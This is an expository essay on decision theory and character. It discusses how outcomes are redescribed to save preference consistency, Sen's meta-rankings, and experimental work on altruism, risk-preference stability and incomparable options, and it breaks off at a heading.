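Suppose someone at a table would like an apple but won't take the last one in the bowl. Nobody there would find her inconsistent. If we treat the last apple as a different option from an apple that leaves another in the bowl, we can assign a utility of 2 to taking an apple that leaves another, 1 to taking nothing and 0 to taking the last apple. She then maximizes utility both when she takes an apple and when she declines the last one.

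*Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou 2018) gives another version, in which a guest chooses between two pieces of fruit and her host gets the other. She takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but she politely takes the small apple over the big one. Her preferences run in a circle, as Maurice's do. Presumably she doesn't mind leaving the host an orange, because he may well like oranges, but leaving him the small apple would be plainly greedy. We can repair her preferences in the same way, by counting "the big apple, leaving the host the small one" as a separate outcome.

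Sen concluded that we can't tell whether choices are consistent from the choices alone, because we also need to know what the person is trying to do or what rules she follows. Someone who takes an apple when there are two but not when there is only one, because she dislikes single-digit odd numbers, makes the same choices as a guest who leaves the last apple out of politeness.

### What an action stands for

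The guest may be thinking of the next person who wants an apple. In that case, "the last apple" is shorthand for the ordinary consequence that somebody else goes without. But suppose everyone has gone to bed, the family leaves for a month in the morning, and the apple will otherwise go in the bin. Some guests would then eat it, but others still wouldn't, because they don't want to be the kind of person who takes the last one.

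We can include that in the outcome if taking the apple would make her greedier in future, since a change in her habits is a consequence like any other. It is harder to include if taking one apple in an empty house will change nothing about her. In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), Robert Nozick holds that a person may value an action because of what it stands for, and he calls this symbolic utility. A dieter may refuse one slice of cake because it stands for all the slices he would like to refuse, although a single slice makes no difference to his weight.

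Nozick counts this value separately from the outcomes. He proposes that people maximise "decision value", a weighted sum of three quantities. The first is expected utility calculated from what the action would cause. The second is expected utility calculated from what the action would indicate, since even an action that changes nothing may be good or bad news about the person who does it. The third is the action's symbolic utility.

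We could keep expected utility by describing the outcome as "having taken the last apple". This works for the guest's two evenings, with utilities of 2, 1 and 0, but it runs into trouble when we try to measure those utilities with lotteries. We found Ana's utility for the research post by comparing it with a lottery between the village and the clinic. To do the same for the guest, we would have to compare having nothing with a lottery that might give her the last apple. But if a coin toss gives her the apple, she hasn't helped herself to it, so what she dislikes about taking it is gone. If she finds it greedy even to enter the lottery, she minds that whichever way the coin lands, and we still haven't isolated the outcome we wanted to measure.

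The description of the outcome also has to include her and the present occasion. Suppose that taking the last apple tonight would ensure that she declined it on five later visits. If she only wanted as many polite acts as possible, she would take it. A polite person would probably find this absurd. We can avoid the result by giving a very low utility to "being greedy now", but then we are using our understanding of manners to decide which outcomes to distinguish.

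In *Nozick, Ramsey, and Symbolic Utility* (2008), Cooper connects Nozick's idea with Frank Ramsey's 1926 method for measuring beliefs and desires. Ramsey started from what he called ethically neutral propositions. A proposition is ethically neutral for someone if she never cares, for its own sake, whether it is true. For most people, "this coin will land heads" is ethically neutral. Ramsey then looked for an ethically neutral proposition that the person considers exactly as likely as not. A proposition passes this test if she prefers one prize to another but doesn't mind whether she gets the better prize when the proposition is true or when it is false.

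The example of a loyal football fan shows why he needed neutrality. Suppose she thinks her team has an even chance of winning on Saturday, and she can choose between £50 if it wins and £50 if it loses. She bets on a win because she would feel like a traitor if she made money from a defeat. If we ignored her loyalty, we would wrongly conclude that she thinks her team is more likely to win than lose. A coin toss is better for measuring her other attitudes because she doesn't care which side lands up.

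Cooper takes the resemblance between non-neutral propositions and symbolic utility as evidence that symbolic utility is part of the apparatus from which we construct expected utility. He concludes that decision value should replace expected utility as the central idea of the theory, and that expected utility is a good enough approximation when nothing symbolic is at stake. The example of the fan does show that we have to know which things have a special meaning for someone before we can measure anything else about her. It doesn't quite establish that symbolic value needs its own term in the formula, since we could still treat "£50 won from my team's defeat" as an outcome with a low utility. But she may be bothered by having *chosen* to bet against her team. If so, we would have the same difficulty putting that outcome into a lottery as we had with the apple.

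Ramsey's procedure also gives Humeans some encouragement, because it requires us to find out what the fan cares about but not to decide whether football is worth caring about.

### Letting the person's own concerns decide

James Dreier, who hopes to defend a moderate Humean view, proposes a test that relies only on the person's own attitudes. If Maurice's preferences are transitive under the new description, he prefers H₁ to M, meaning he would rather stay at home without having turned down the mountains than go mountaineering. Nobody can offer him this choice, because whenever he can go mountaineering, staying at home means turning it down. But Dreier thinks Maurice can imagine it by setting the cowardice aside. If he would then rather stay at home, his preferences are transitive. If he would still rather go mountaineering, they form the circle H₁ ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H₁, and cowardice was not the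 real explanation. Maurice also fails if he never noticed that his preferences ran in a circle. So a person can fail this test, and we can apply it without any opinion about cowardice.

Mamou replies with the example of a woman called Mauricette, who loves skiing and so prefers the mountains to home. She loves cities even more, so she prefers Rome to the mountains. But she prefers home to Rome, because being in Italy when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. Her choices are the same as Maurice's and just as understandable. Yet nothing suggests that she would pass a test about home and the mountains, since her choice between them has no connection to cowardice.

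I think her case is a reason to ask a different question rather than to give up the test. For Mauricette, Rome is the outcome that changes depending on the alternatives. We should ask whether she would prefer Rome without the homesickness to staying at home, and she probably would. Mamou anticipates this kind of reply and objects that people would have to check a great many imaginary preferences before they could call themselves rational. But Mauricette needn't check them all, because she knows that homesickness is what bothers her. She has to understand her own concerns before she can pick the right question.

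Filipović's objection is more serious. He thinks Herb could also pass the test, since Herb may say he does prefer "Fiat instead of Renault" both to Volkswagen and to "Fiat instead of Volkswagen". Filipović concludes that limits based on a person's own concerns will always be too permissive. A person's interests determine both which outcomes he distinguishes and how he ranks them, so the distinctions and rankings are unlikely ever to conflict.

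But they can disagree, as Herb's case shows. If he cares only about his return, he has no reason to rank the two Fiat outcomes differently, because the shares will pay the same either way, so he has made a mistake by the standard of his own goal. If he sincerely wants never to have chosen Fiat over Volkswagen, and would accept a lower return for the sake of it, he may baffle us, but he hasn't contradicted himself. He is a coherent eccentric, like the man who doesn't care about pain on Tuesdays.

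For this to work, Herb's choices can't be our only evidence of what he cares about. Adrian Piper gives an example in *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*. Sylvester has decided that he would be happier as a rich dentist than as a poet, but he finds himself writing poems, going to readings and neglecting his patients, which deeply troubles him. If we always inferred people's priorities from what they do, nobody could ever act against their priorities. Sylvester's regret over the cavities he isn't filling and the money he isn't making gives us good reason not to conclude that poetry has become his top priority.

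Philip Pettit's limit on redescription, which would help the father but not Marta, also relies on what the person cares about. Mamou illustrates Pettit's view with John, who would like to go to the cinema but knows that his mother would be disappointed. John wants and doesn't want the same evening out, because it has one property that attracts him and another that puts him off. Pettit thinks such properties are what really motivate people. He infers that decision theory depends on ordinary psychology to determine which outcomes are the same.

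Mamou argues that decision theorists always assume a description of the options already includes everything the person cares about, and only then test her preferences for consistency. He would leave it to a separate theory to determine which descriptions are good. He applies this to an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which a disease will kill 600 people unless somebody acts. Most people prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving all 600. Yet most also prefer a one-third chance that nobody dies to the certainty that 400 die. The two sure options have the same result, and so do the two gambles. People with both preferences are therefore inconsistent if they care only about how many live and die, but not if "saved" and "not dead" really differ in some way that matters to them.

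It may be impossible to describe everything that matters to a person. *Rational Powers in Action II*, a post about a book on rational action, gives the example of Mary, who prefers apples to pears. She wouldn't prefer a rotten apple, so perhaps she prefers *fresh* apples to pears. But she might like an ideal, juicy pear better than a fresh apple that is dry and low-quality. However carefully we specify the two options, someone could invent a case in which her preference reverses. In practice, we stop adding detail when we think we have covered what she would mention herself. That is usually good enough, but it makes our judgment of her coherence depend on how well we know her.

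### Broome's standard and ours

Broome's own standard is also hard to apply. Filipović changes the story so that Maurice isn't worried about cowardice. Instead, he would feel silly watching a documentary about mountains at home after refusing to visit real ones. Filipović thinks we can't say whether this feeling makes staying at home worse in a way that justifies Maurice's preference without first deciding whether it is rational for him to care about feeling silly. And if silliness counts, we need a reason why Herb's hatred of certain comparisons doesn't.

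It helps to ask whether the difference lasts beyond the moment of choosing. Maurice would still know on Sunday evening that he had avoided the mountains, and he might well feel silly throughout the documentary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory describes a buyer who notices speed when comparing cars A and B, safety when comparing B and C, and beauty when comparing A and C. She could easily end up with circular preferences. Broome would say that if the comparison changes something about the car for her, we should include that change in the description, and if it changes nothing, she should value the car equally in both comparisons. Once she has driven car B home, it is just as fast and safe whichever car she compared it with. The comparison only affected what she noticed, so splitting B into two outcomes would hide her mistake.

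We can ask the same about Ana, and her friends could probably guess the answer. If she would still think years later, on bad days at the clinic, that she never had a chance at the village, then the two ways of getting the clinic are different outcomes to her. If she would forget the draw within a week of starting, her preference breaks independence, and she might want to reconsider it.

This question is about what stays with Ana, not what ought to, so a Humean can use it. But when her friends guess the answer, they rely on their sense of what someone like her would naturally mind. David Lewis's principle of charity suggests that we can hardly interpret anyone without some view of what is worth caring about. The Humean can accept this, because evidence about a particular person can overrule the view we started with. If Herb lost money year after year to avoid buying Fiat instead of Volkswagen,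 and was relieved each time, we would eventually have to believe that he cared about it. On Broome's view, this evidence wouldn't help Herb, because he would still lack a good reason.

Broome's way of limiting redescription therefore has a disadvantage that the Humean way doesn't. Filipović asks why anyone should follow an axiom that requires her to ignore differences she cares about, since she would often get less of what she wants. He would rather leave the outcomes as they were and accept that transitivity is a requirement in some areas of life and not in others. Maurice's outcomes would then not need to be redescribed, but we would still have to say in which areas transitivity is required.

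### Wedgwood's case against Humean preferences

A Humean who relies on people's own concerns still has to explain what a preference is. Wedgwood considers whether preferences are likings, choices or judgements of value, and argues that on every explanation open to a Humean, a rational person's preferences may violate the axioms.

Likings are plainly unsuitable. A woman may like a friend's company because he is witty and dislike it because he is callous towards other people. These mixed feelings aren't irrational, but they don't give her a ranking of evenings with him and evenings without him. She can form a ranking by thinking it over and reaching an overall view, but Wedgwood thinks the result is closer to a choice or a judgement than to a liking.

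Choices do better, because a person can choose after considering everything. To allow for ties, Wedgwood supposes that she first decides which options are eligible and then picks one of those. On this account, she prefers one option to another if she would count the first as eligible but not the second. But what she counts as eligible can depend on what else is available. Suppose she is considering a career in the army or the church, and neither seems better to her, though they don't seem exactly equal either.

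| Options | Eligible |
|---|---|
| army; church | both |
| army; army with $500 more pay; church | army with $500 more pay; church |

On the first menu, she has no preference between the ordinary army career and the church. On the second, she rejects the ordinary army career, because she could have the same career with more pay, but she still counts the church as eligible. So she now prefers the church to the ordinary army career. No single utility function can represent both facts. Nor can a set of utility functions, which theorists often use for people with gaps in their preferences, because preferring the church requires every function in the set to rank it above the ordinary army career, while having no preference requires at least one function not to.

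We could label each career with its menu, as we did with Herb's shares. But Wedgwood points out that the theorem's proof requires the same outcome to appear in many different lotteries. We calculated Ana's preference about the coin toss by assuming that the research post was worth 0.7 to her both as a sure thing and as a possible prize. If these were two different outcomes, we could infer nothing about one from her answer about the other.

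A Humean might reply that only choices between two options reveal preferences. *Ethics out of Economics* (Broome, 1999) gives a definition of this kind that is common in economics books. The future soldier or priest would then have no preference between the church and either army career, though she would prefer the better-paid army career to the ordinary one. When offered all three careers, she could reject the ordinary army career because of that one preference. I think this answers the example of the two careers. It doesn't resolve Maurice's case, because his preferences run in a circle even if we offer him only two holidays at a time.

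Wedgwood also objects to this reply because a preference in this sense is only a disposition to choose, and he doubts that reason requires a person's dispositions to fit together as closely as her actual attitudes must. Being disposed to believe one thing in the morning and the opposite in the evening may be harmless if she never believes both at once. Similarly, Maurice may never have to think about all three holidays together.

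That leaves judgements of value. Wedgwood suggests that a person prefers the option with the greater *expected* goodness, averaged over what she thinks may be true, rather than the option she thinks is probably better. If she gives a 51% chance to A being better by 1 unit and a 49% chance to B being better by 100, she would be foolish to choose A. Preferences based on expected goodness automatically satisfy axioms such as transitivity and independence, as long as her probabilities are coherent. But according to Wedgwood, this is no longer a Humean theory, because she is choosing on the basis of what she believes to be good, and utility, as a measure of preference, plays no part in the explanation.

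According to a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, José Luis Bermúdez thinks theories based on goodness instead of preference can't guide action, because people can't use facts about what is objectively better in their practical reasoning. This is less of a problem for Wedgwood's version, which relies on what a person believes about goodness and how confident she is.

A Humean may also wonder how much of his view he has lost. When Ana judges that the village practice would be better than the research post, she may mean only that it would serve what she cares about better. She can reach this overall evaluation by reflection, so it is more than a liking, but she doesn't have to choose anything or believe that everyone ought to share her concerns. Wedgwood considers Daniel Hausman's proposal that preferences are "total subjective comparative evaluations" and says it isn't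 clear how these differ from value judgements. The difference could be that Ana's judgement is about what matters to her. But Wedgwood would be right that her concerns then explain her preference, and that her utilities only record it.

Wedgwood calls this kind of goodness choiceworthiness, and he allows it to depend on which options are available and to leave some of them unranked. So the polite guest can say that an apple is worth taking when there are two in the bowl but not when it is the last, without pretending that she was choosing between different kinds of apple. But we can then no longer give the apple a single number that applies whatever the other options are.

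## Can one ranking describe a recognisable person?

Economists usually describe a person by a single ranking of her options. Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, complains that they take this one ranking to reflect her interests, represent her welfare, summarise what she thinks ought to be done, and describe what she actually chooses. These can differ. Suppose Ana gives up a quiet Sunday to drive a patient to his brother's funeral. A ranking that puts the drive above the quiet Sunday correctly describes her choice. If the same ranking also represented her welfare, the drive would have left her better off, but it may not have. Sen thinks that someone who had no use for such distinctions might be perfectly consistent but would also be a bit of a fool.

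He most wants to keep the distinction between sympathy and commitment. If hearing about torture makes you feel sick, your concern for the victims is sympathy. If it doesn't make you feel any worse off, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, your concern is commitment. Economists can fit sympathy into their usual picture fairly easily, because a sympathetic person is happier when other people are. Commitment is harder to fit in, because it can lead someone to choose an option she expects to leave her worse off.

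Sen illustrates the difference between sympathy and commitment with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first boy complains that this was unfair, the second asks which apple he would have taken. "The smaller one, of course", he says. The second boy points out that this is the one he got. Sen explains that the first boy would have lost nothing if he would have chosen the small apple out of sympathy. His anger suggests that he would have chosen it out of commitment, even though it left him worse off.

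Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, finds two kinds of sympathy in Sen's essay, a feeling and a motive that leads people to act. Someone can feel for a neighbour without helping. In a book on Sen's ideas, Peacock also argues that the apples example leaves much unclear. The first boy might be angry, for instance, because he wanted the credit for being generous. But the example does show how little we learn from a ranking. A sympathetic boy and a committed one would both rank the small apple above the large one when choosing for themselves. If they fell out with their friend, the sympathetic boy would probably start taking the large apple and the committed boy might not.

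### Rankings of rankings

Sen's remedy is to describe a person by several rankings and then to rank those rankings. Suppose Julia has £100 to spare. She can keep it, give it to her sister or give it to a famine charity.

| What the ranking represents | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her interests, leaving out sympathy | keep | sister | charity |
| Her welfare, including sympathy | sister | keep | charity |
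| What she chooses | sister | charity | keep |
| What she thinks is right | charity | sister | keep |

Each row is transitive, so we could assign utilities to any of them. We learn from all four rows together, but not from any single row, that Julia is fond of her sister, gives away more than suits her, and gives less to strangers than she thinks she should.

We can also ask Julia which row she would most like to live by. She might rank the bottom row highest, followed by the third, second and first rows. This is a ranking of rankings, which Sen calls a meta-ranking. Another person might make all the same choices as Julia but think anyone who lived by the bottom row would be a prig. A meta-ranking can also describe a smoker who wishes she enjoyed smoking less. She prefers smoking to not smoking, but she would prefer to have a different preference.

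Daniel Hausman accepts that people have these concerns but would reserve the word "preference" for a person's total comparative evaluation of two options, which already takes account of her commitments. In Julia's case, only the third row would describe her preferences. The first two rows would describe her interests and welfare, and the last would describe a moral judgement that influences her preferences without determining them.

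Sen has argued in later work that people sometimes set their own goals aside altogether. A passenger on a plane might pull down his window shade so that his neighbour can see a computer game better, although he likes the sunshine and thinks the game is a waste of time. Hausman can reply that the passenger still prefers, all things considered, to be obliging. This seems the better way to use the word if we want to explain choices, since otherwise we would need a second theory to explain polite behaviour. But a preference in this sense results from many concerns, and we usually can't work out what they were from the preference alone. So Hausman can defend using one ranking without claiming that it describes Julia as well as the whole table does.

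### A formula for generosity

A formula may still describe one trait well. The best evidence is an experiment by Andreoni and Miller (2002), reported in *Giving According to GARP*. They asked 176 economics students to divide tokens between themselves and another, anonymous student. Each student solved eight or eleven of these problems. In one, each of 60 tokens was worth 1 point if the student kept it and 2 points if she passed it on. In another, these values were reversed. Each point was worth 10 cents, and the experimenters paid both students for one problem picked at random.

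Andreoni and Miller use "preference" for what people's choices reveal. They tested whether each student's choices satisfied the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. Roughly, GARP requires that if someone's choices show that she ranks one result at least as high as another, she doesn't choose the second when she could have had the first with tokens to spare.

Suppose a student divides 60 tokens between herself and another student. When each token she keeps is worth two points and each token she passes is worth one, she passes 50, so she gets 20 points and the other student gets 50. When the values are reversed, she passes only 10, so she gets 50 points and the other student gets 20. In each case, she could have produced the result she chose in the other case and still had 15 tokens left to divide. If more points are always better, no utility function fits both choices.

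Eighteen students violated GARP or a similar condition, but for fourteen of them a tiny change in their choices would have removed the violation. Andreoni and Miller considered only three students' violations serious, so more than 98% of the students were consistent or very nearly so. Random choices usually fail this test. When Andreoni and Miller simulated people who divided the tokens at random, 78% violated the conditions in the version with eight problems, and 95% did in the version with eleven.

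Many students also followed a very simple formula:

| What the student maximises | Tokens passed out of 60 when passing pays double | Tokens passed out of 60 when keeping pays double | Students who fit exactly | Students who fit exactly or are nearest to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her own payoff | 0 | 0 | 23% | 47% |
| The smaller of the two payoffs | 20 | 40 | 14% | 30% |
| The sum of the two payoffs | 60 | 0 | 6% | 22% |

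So 43% of the students fit one of the three formulas exactly. For the others, Andreoni and Miller used a more flexible one. If s is the student's own payoff and o is the other student's, her utility is

u(s, o) = [a·sᵖ + (1 − a)·oᵖ]^(1/p).

The number a measures how much weight she gives to herself, and p measures how willing she is to accept unequal payoffs for a larger total. They estimated both numbers for each of three groups. For students who were close to maximising the sum, a was 0.58 and p was 0.67. A student with these values would pass about 37 of the 60 tokens when passing pays double and about 5 when keeping pays double. In the group closest to equal payoffs, a student would pass about 21 and 26 tokens respectively.

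This result is encouraging for anyone who hopes to describe character with formulas. If we know that a student maximises the smaller payoff, we can predict how she will divide any number of tokens at any price. The formulas also distinguish generous people who want everybody to have the same amount from those who want the money to go where it does the most good, though we might otherwise describe both with the same word.

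People aren't always this consistent, though. Andreoni and Miller mention an earlier experiment by Reinhard Sippel with eight goods, ranging from Coca-Cola to video games, in which 95% of subjects violated GARP. Dividing points between two people is a simpler task. It also didn't involve lotteries, so even the most consistent student might have violated the independence axiom if Andreoni and Miller had tested it. In *Giving According to GARP*, a review with the same title as the original article, Eckel reports that other researchers have since used the method many times. She says Andreoni and Miller were the first to show that people differ markedly in their preferences for giving.

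The formulas leave out the students' reasons. One student might divide the money equally because she would feel bad for the other, a second because she thinks it is fair, and a third because she doesn't want the experimenters to think she is greedy. In the problems where keeping and passing paid the same, students gave away 23% on average. Andreoni and Miller note that people gave only 9% and 15% in two other studies that used a "double-blind" procedure, designed to stop even the experimenters from connecting people with their choices. The studies and participants were different, but the gap suggests that some apparently generous people care about who is watching.

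Andreoni and Miller also found behaviour that none of the three simple formulas can explain. In an extra part of the experiment, they fixed how many points each person would get and let 34 of the students decide what a point was worth, from 0 to 10 cents. For example, a student due 10 points when the other student was due 130 could choose 10 cents, which paid them $1 and $13, or 6 cents, which paid them $0.60 and $7.80. A student who maximised her own payoff, the smaller payoff or the sum would always choose 10 cents. Eight of the 34 sometimes chose less, mostly when the other student was due more points. So a formula that describes how someone shares may not show that she is also envious.

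### Preferences and personality traits

Psychologists' most widely used short description of character is the Big Five, which scores people on openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. If economists and psychologists were measuring the same features of people in different ways, we would expect their scores to agree.

In *The Relationship between Economic Preferences and Psychological Personality Measures* (2012), Becker, Deckers and colleagues tested this with 489 students in Bonn. They used choices about real money to measure patience, willingness to take risks, trust, altruism, and readiness to return favours and to punish unfairness. To measure altruism, they gave each student 300 points and let her donate any number of them to a charity. The students also filled in questionnaires about the Big Five personality traits and about how much control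 they felt they had over their lives.

This gave 36 correlations between an economic preference and a personality score. A correlation measures how closely two scores follow a straight line, from 0 (not at all) to 1 or −1 (perfectly). Only eleven of the correlations were further from zero than 0.1. The largest was 0.20, between agreeableness and returning favours, which means that differences in agreeableness account for only about 4% of the differences in how much people gave back. The correlation between agreeableness and donating to charity was 0.19. Becker and colleagues also looked for curved relationships that a correlation would miss and found little sign of them.

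They found somewhat stronger correlations in a survey of 14,243 people in Germany, who described their own patience, altruism and other preferences in questionnaires. The strongest was −0.38, between agreeableness and taking revenge. The method may explain some of this, since a person who likes to think of herself as kind can say so in both questionnaires.

Becker and colleagues found that both sets of measures helped predict health, life satisfaction, wages, unemployment and years of education. Together, the two sets explained about 60% more of the differences between people than one alone, but still only between 6% and 18% of them. The improvement suggests that each set contains some information the other lacks.

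The Big Five are also a crude description of character, so we shouldn't conclude that preferences don't express it. Becker and colleagues point out that each of the five traits combines many narrower ones, and that some include abilities and beliefs as well as preferences. Conscientiousness, for example, depends partly on a person's ability to work hard. Ana might get a high score for agreeableness and donate most of her points, but we couldn't learn from either fact that she hates not knowing how a patient's illness ended.

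### Which measures last?

The students in Andreoni and Miller's experiment made consistent choices over about an hour. Character has to last longer than that, so we also need to know whether people give similar answers months later. Researchers have studied this most thoroughly for attitudes to risk.

For *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (2017), Frey, Pedroni and colleagues had 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin spend a day completing 39 measures of risk-taking. Some were questions about attitudes, such as whether the person generally likes to take risks. Others were about habits such as smoking and gambling. The rest were tasks, such as choosing between lotteries or pumping up a simulated balloon. Six months later, 109 of the participants did everything again.

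Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined data on 358 such measures from 579,114 people. They estimated how reliable each kind of measure is, meaning how much of the difference between people's scores is more than random error. Here are the averages from the two studies:

| Kind of measure | Correlation after six months (Frey and colleagues) | Reliability (Bagaïni and colleagues) | Correlation with other measures of the same kind (Bagaïni and colleagues) |
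|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes people report | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Habits people report | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Choices in tasks | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

So people's descriptions of themselves were more stable than their choices in tasks. Different kinds of measures were barely correlated, with average correlations of about 0.1 or less in the larger study. Pedroni, Frey and colleagues (2017) likewise report in *The risk elicitation puzzle* that people's preference for risk changes considerably with how it is measured.

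Frey and colleagues found a general willingness to take risks that was very stable, with scores six months apart correlating at 0.85. They calculated this willingness from what their measures had in common, and it showed up in people's reported attitudes and habits but hardly at all in their choices in the tasks. It was only weakly related to the Big Five personality traits.

These results are a problem for the method that gave us Ana's 0.7, because it relies on choices between lotteries. If her answer would be 0.5 in the spring and 0.8 in the autumn, the 0.7 is a poor guide to her lasting character, however well it fits her other answers from the same day.

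Frey and colleagues cite a review of research on impulsiveness in which people's descriptions of themselves had a correlation of about 0.5 with descriptions by others who knew them, while laboratory tasks had a correlation of only about 0.1 with those descriptions. This counts against a reasonable objection that a defender of the method could raise, that people's self-descriptions are stable only because they have a fixed idea of themselves, which may be wrong. Agreement with people who know her is the right kind of evidence for whether a person is recognisable to others.

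A better defence is that the tasks may not engage people's real concerns. Frey and colleagues suggest that the payments may be too small, and Bagaïni and colleagues suggest that laboratory tasks are so highly structured that they leave little room for people's own tendencies. Someone may pump up a balloon carelessly on Tuesday and cautiously on Friday because she doesn't much care whether it bursts. Ana cares a great deal about where she works, so her choices between lotteries over jobs could be far more stable than these averages indicate, though we would have to ask her again in six months to find out.

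### With whom, and when

The measures of risk and the Big Five describe people by how much of a quality they have on average. Psychologists have long known that such averages hide a lot of variation. *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (Mischel, 2004) describes Theodore Newcomb's study of 51 boys in 21 situations at a summer camp in the 1920s. Newcomb wanted to know whether a boy who was outgoing in one situation, such as talking at meals, was also outgoing in others. The average correlation was only about 0.14, which shocked him so much that he eventually left personality research for social psychology.

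One response is to treat the variation as noise and average over as many situations as possible, but Walter Mischel thinks this throws away some of the most revealing facts about people. He imagines two people with the same average score for aggressiveness. One bullies his subordinates and is charming to his superiors, and the other does the reverse. Anyone who had worked with both would describe them very differently. Mischel remarks that nearly every character study in literature portrays such patterns.

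*A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (Mischel and Shoda, 1995) reports evidence from another summer camp that such patterns can be stable. Over six weeks, observers watched children aged 7 to 13 for an average of 167 hours each and recorded how each child behaved in five situations: when another child teased or provoked him, when another child approached him in a friendly way, and when an adult praised, warned or punished him. The researchers then compared each child's behaviour with the norm for each situation and checked whether his pattern was the same in two separate sets of observations.

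Child 9 was far more verbally aggressive than the other children after a warning from an adult, but less aggressive than average when another child was friendly. The correlation between this child's two patterns was 0.89. For Child 28, it was 0.49. We can't tell from two children how stable most children's patterns are, and with only five situations, a correlation of 0.49 could easily arise by chance. But Child 9's pattern is easy to understand, and a single score for aggressiveness would hide it.

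People seem to use such patterns when they describe each other. Before the main study, the researchers asked children and staff to tell them everything about particular children, "so I will know him as well as you do". The descriptions included conditions, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". In *Incorporating If ... Then ... Personality Signatures in Person Perception*, Kammrath, Mendoza-Denton and Mischel (2005) later found that observers used someone's stable pattern to infer her motives, and that these inferences helped to explain which traits they thought she had.

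A utility function can include such patterns if we describe the outcomes in enough detail. We could assign one utility to snapping at an adult who has just given a warning and another to snapping at a friendly child. But the list of utilities would get longer with every new situation, and we would still want to know why they go together. If Child 9 hates being told what to do, we can say so briefly and make a reasonable guess about situations nobody observed, such as the child's first week with a strict new teacher.

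A student who divided money equally with a stranger in the experiment on giving may be stingy with her brother or lavish with anyone who flatters her. Andreoni and Miller conclude that theories of altruism may need to include features of the situation. Their formulas describe how people share with an anonymous student in a classroom, which is probably only a small part of a person's character.

### When the ranking changes

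Most people's preferences change over the years, which the axioms allow. Bagaïni and colleagues found that people's answers about risk agree less closely as the gap between tests grows, and that reported attitudes are most stable in middle age. So a utility function that is accurate for someone at thirty may describe her badly at fifty.

The problem is hardest when a choice will change what the person values. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew compares someone in this position to a group whose members disagree but have to make one decision. He proposes that the person should choose by a weighted average of her past, present and future utilities.

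Suppose that Ana currently gives the village practice 10 and the research post 7. If she goes to the village, she will still give it 10 in later life. If she takes the research post, she will grow to love it and give it 12. We also have to assume that we can put her present and later utilities on one scale, which is a large assumption. If the present and the future each get half the weight, the village scores 10 and the research post scores

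0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 12 = 9.5,

so she should go to the village. If the future gets 70% of the weight, the research post scores 10.5 and she should take it instead.

The result depends on the weights, and how someone sets them depends partly on her character. One person is happy to let a new job change her, while another wants above all to stay true to what she cares about now. They could have the same utilities at every age and still make different choices. To describe them, we would need both their utilities at each time and their attitudes to their own future.

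A meta-ranking might help, because a person can aim at the preferences she would rather have. A smoker who wishes she enjoyed smoking less would see losing that enjoyment as an improvement. But a person's meta-ranking can change too. Someone who joins a strict religious order may look back on her old ideals with as much distaste as she once felt for her new ones. The same problem then arises for rankings of rankings.

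When a person's ranking changes, their friends can often still recognise them, even though the old utility function no longer describes their preferences. Suppose Ana takes the research post and, after ten years, ranks it above the village. She now knows the families in the study well, has seen the children grow up, and writes to several of them. Her friends would say she is the same Ana, and her character has changed little, if at all, because the concern that once drew her to the village now ties her to the study.

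The reverse can happen to Ben. He goes to the village because he wants nobody above him, and after ten years he still ranks the three jobs as he did before. But he has become fond of his patients and would now accept a boss if that were the only way to stay with them. His old utilities of 1, 0.7 and 0 could still fit his preferences among the three jobs, even though the change in him would astonish anyone who knew him at medical school.

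A sceptic might say that friends find continuity only because they describe people vaguely. "She cares about people" would fit Ana at any age, and most other doctors too, so the description has to be specific enough that it could turn out to be false. If Ana stopped asking what had happened to the families who left the study, her friends would have to admit that she no longer cared in the way she used to, even if she still ranked the research post first.

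## Does good character sometimes show in a refusal to rank or trade?

The completeness axiom requires a person to have a view about every pair of options. Some people have no view about an important choice, even after long thought. Others know which of two things they prefer but won't discuss exchanging one for the other. We sometimes think better of people for either kind of refusal, but only those without a view violate the axiom.

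### A clarinet and a salary

Joseph Raz's standard example, from 1986, is a person, here called Nora, who could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. She has worked in a law office and played in an orchestra, so she knows what both lives are like, and she doesn't prefer either. If they were equally good to her, a small improvement to one would make her prefer it. When the law firm raises its offer by $1,000 a year, Nora prefers the better-paid law job to the original one, but she still doesn't prefer it to the orchestra.

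Write L for the law job, L⁺ for the law job with the raise and C for the clarinet. If L and C were equally good to her, we would have

L⁺ ≻ L ∼ C,

and by transitivity she would prefer L⁺ to C. She doesn't, so L and C are not equally good to her. She doesn't prefer either one, so her preferences have a gap and completeness fails. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007), versions of this "small improvement argument" go back to the 1950s. Wedgwood's example of someone choosing between the army and the church has the same pattern.

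Donald Regan objects that a person like Nora may only be uncertain whether one career is better or the two are exactly equal. But uncertainty doesn't quite explain the pattern. If Nora had estimated how good each career was likely to be and the estimates came out equal, an extra $1,000 should have made her prefer the career that offered it. She would have to be so uncertain that she had no estimate at all, and then it is hard to see what her preference between the careers could consist in.

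In *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, Chang (1997) defends the argument by gradually changing one option, here the law firm's salary. Nora would join the firm for several million dollars a year, but would play the clarinet if the firm paid starvation wages. If she preferred one career to the other at every salary in between, a single extra dollar would at some point change her preference, which is hard to believe. It is just as hard to believe that the careers are exactly equal at one particular salary, because a dollar more or less would still decide the matter.

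John Broome accepts that neither career is clearly better within a certain range of salaries, but he thinks "better" is vague there, as "bald" is vague for some men. He relies on a controversial principle: if it is false that A is better than B, and not false that B is better than A, then B is better than A. Critics have produced many counterexamples. If Broome is right, it may be neither true nor false that Nora prefers the orchestra. That would explain her case differently, but it still wouldn't give her a single utility function.

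### On a par

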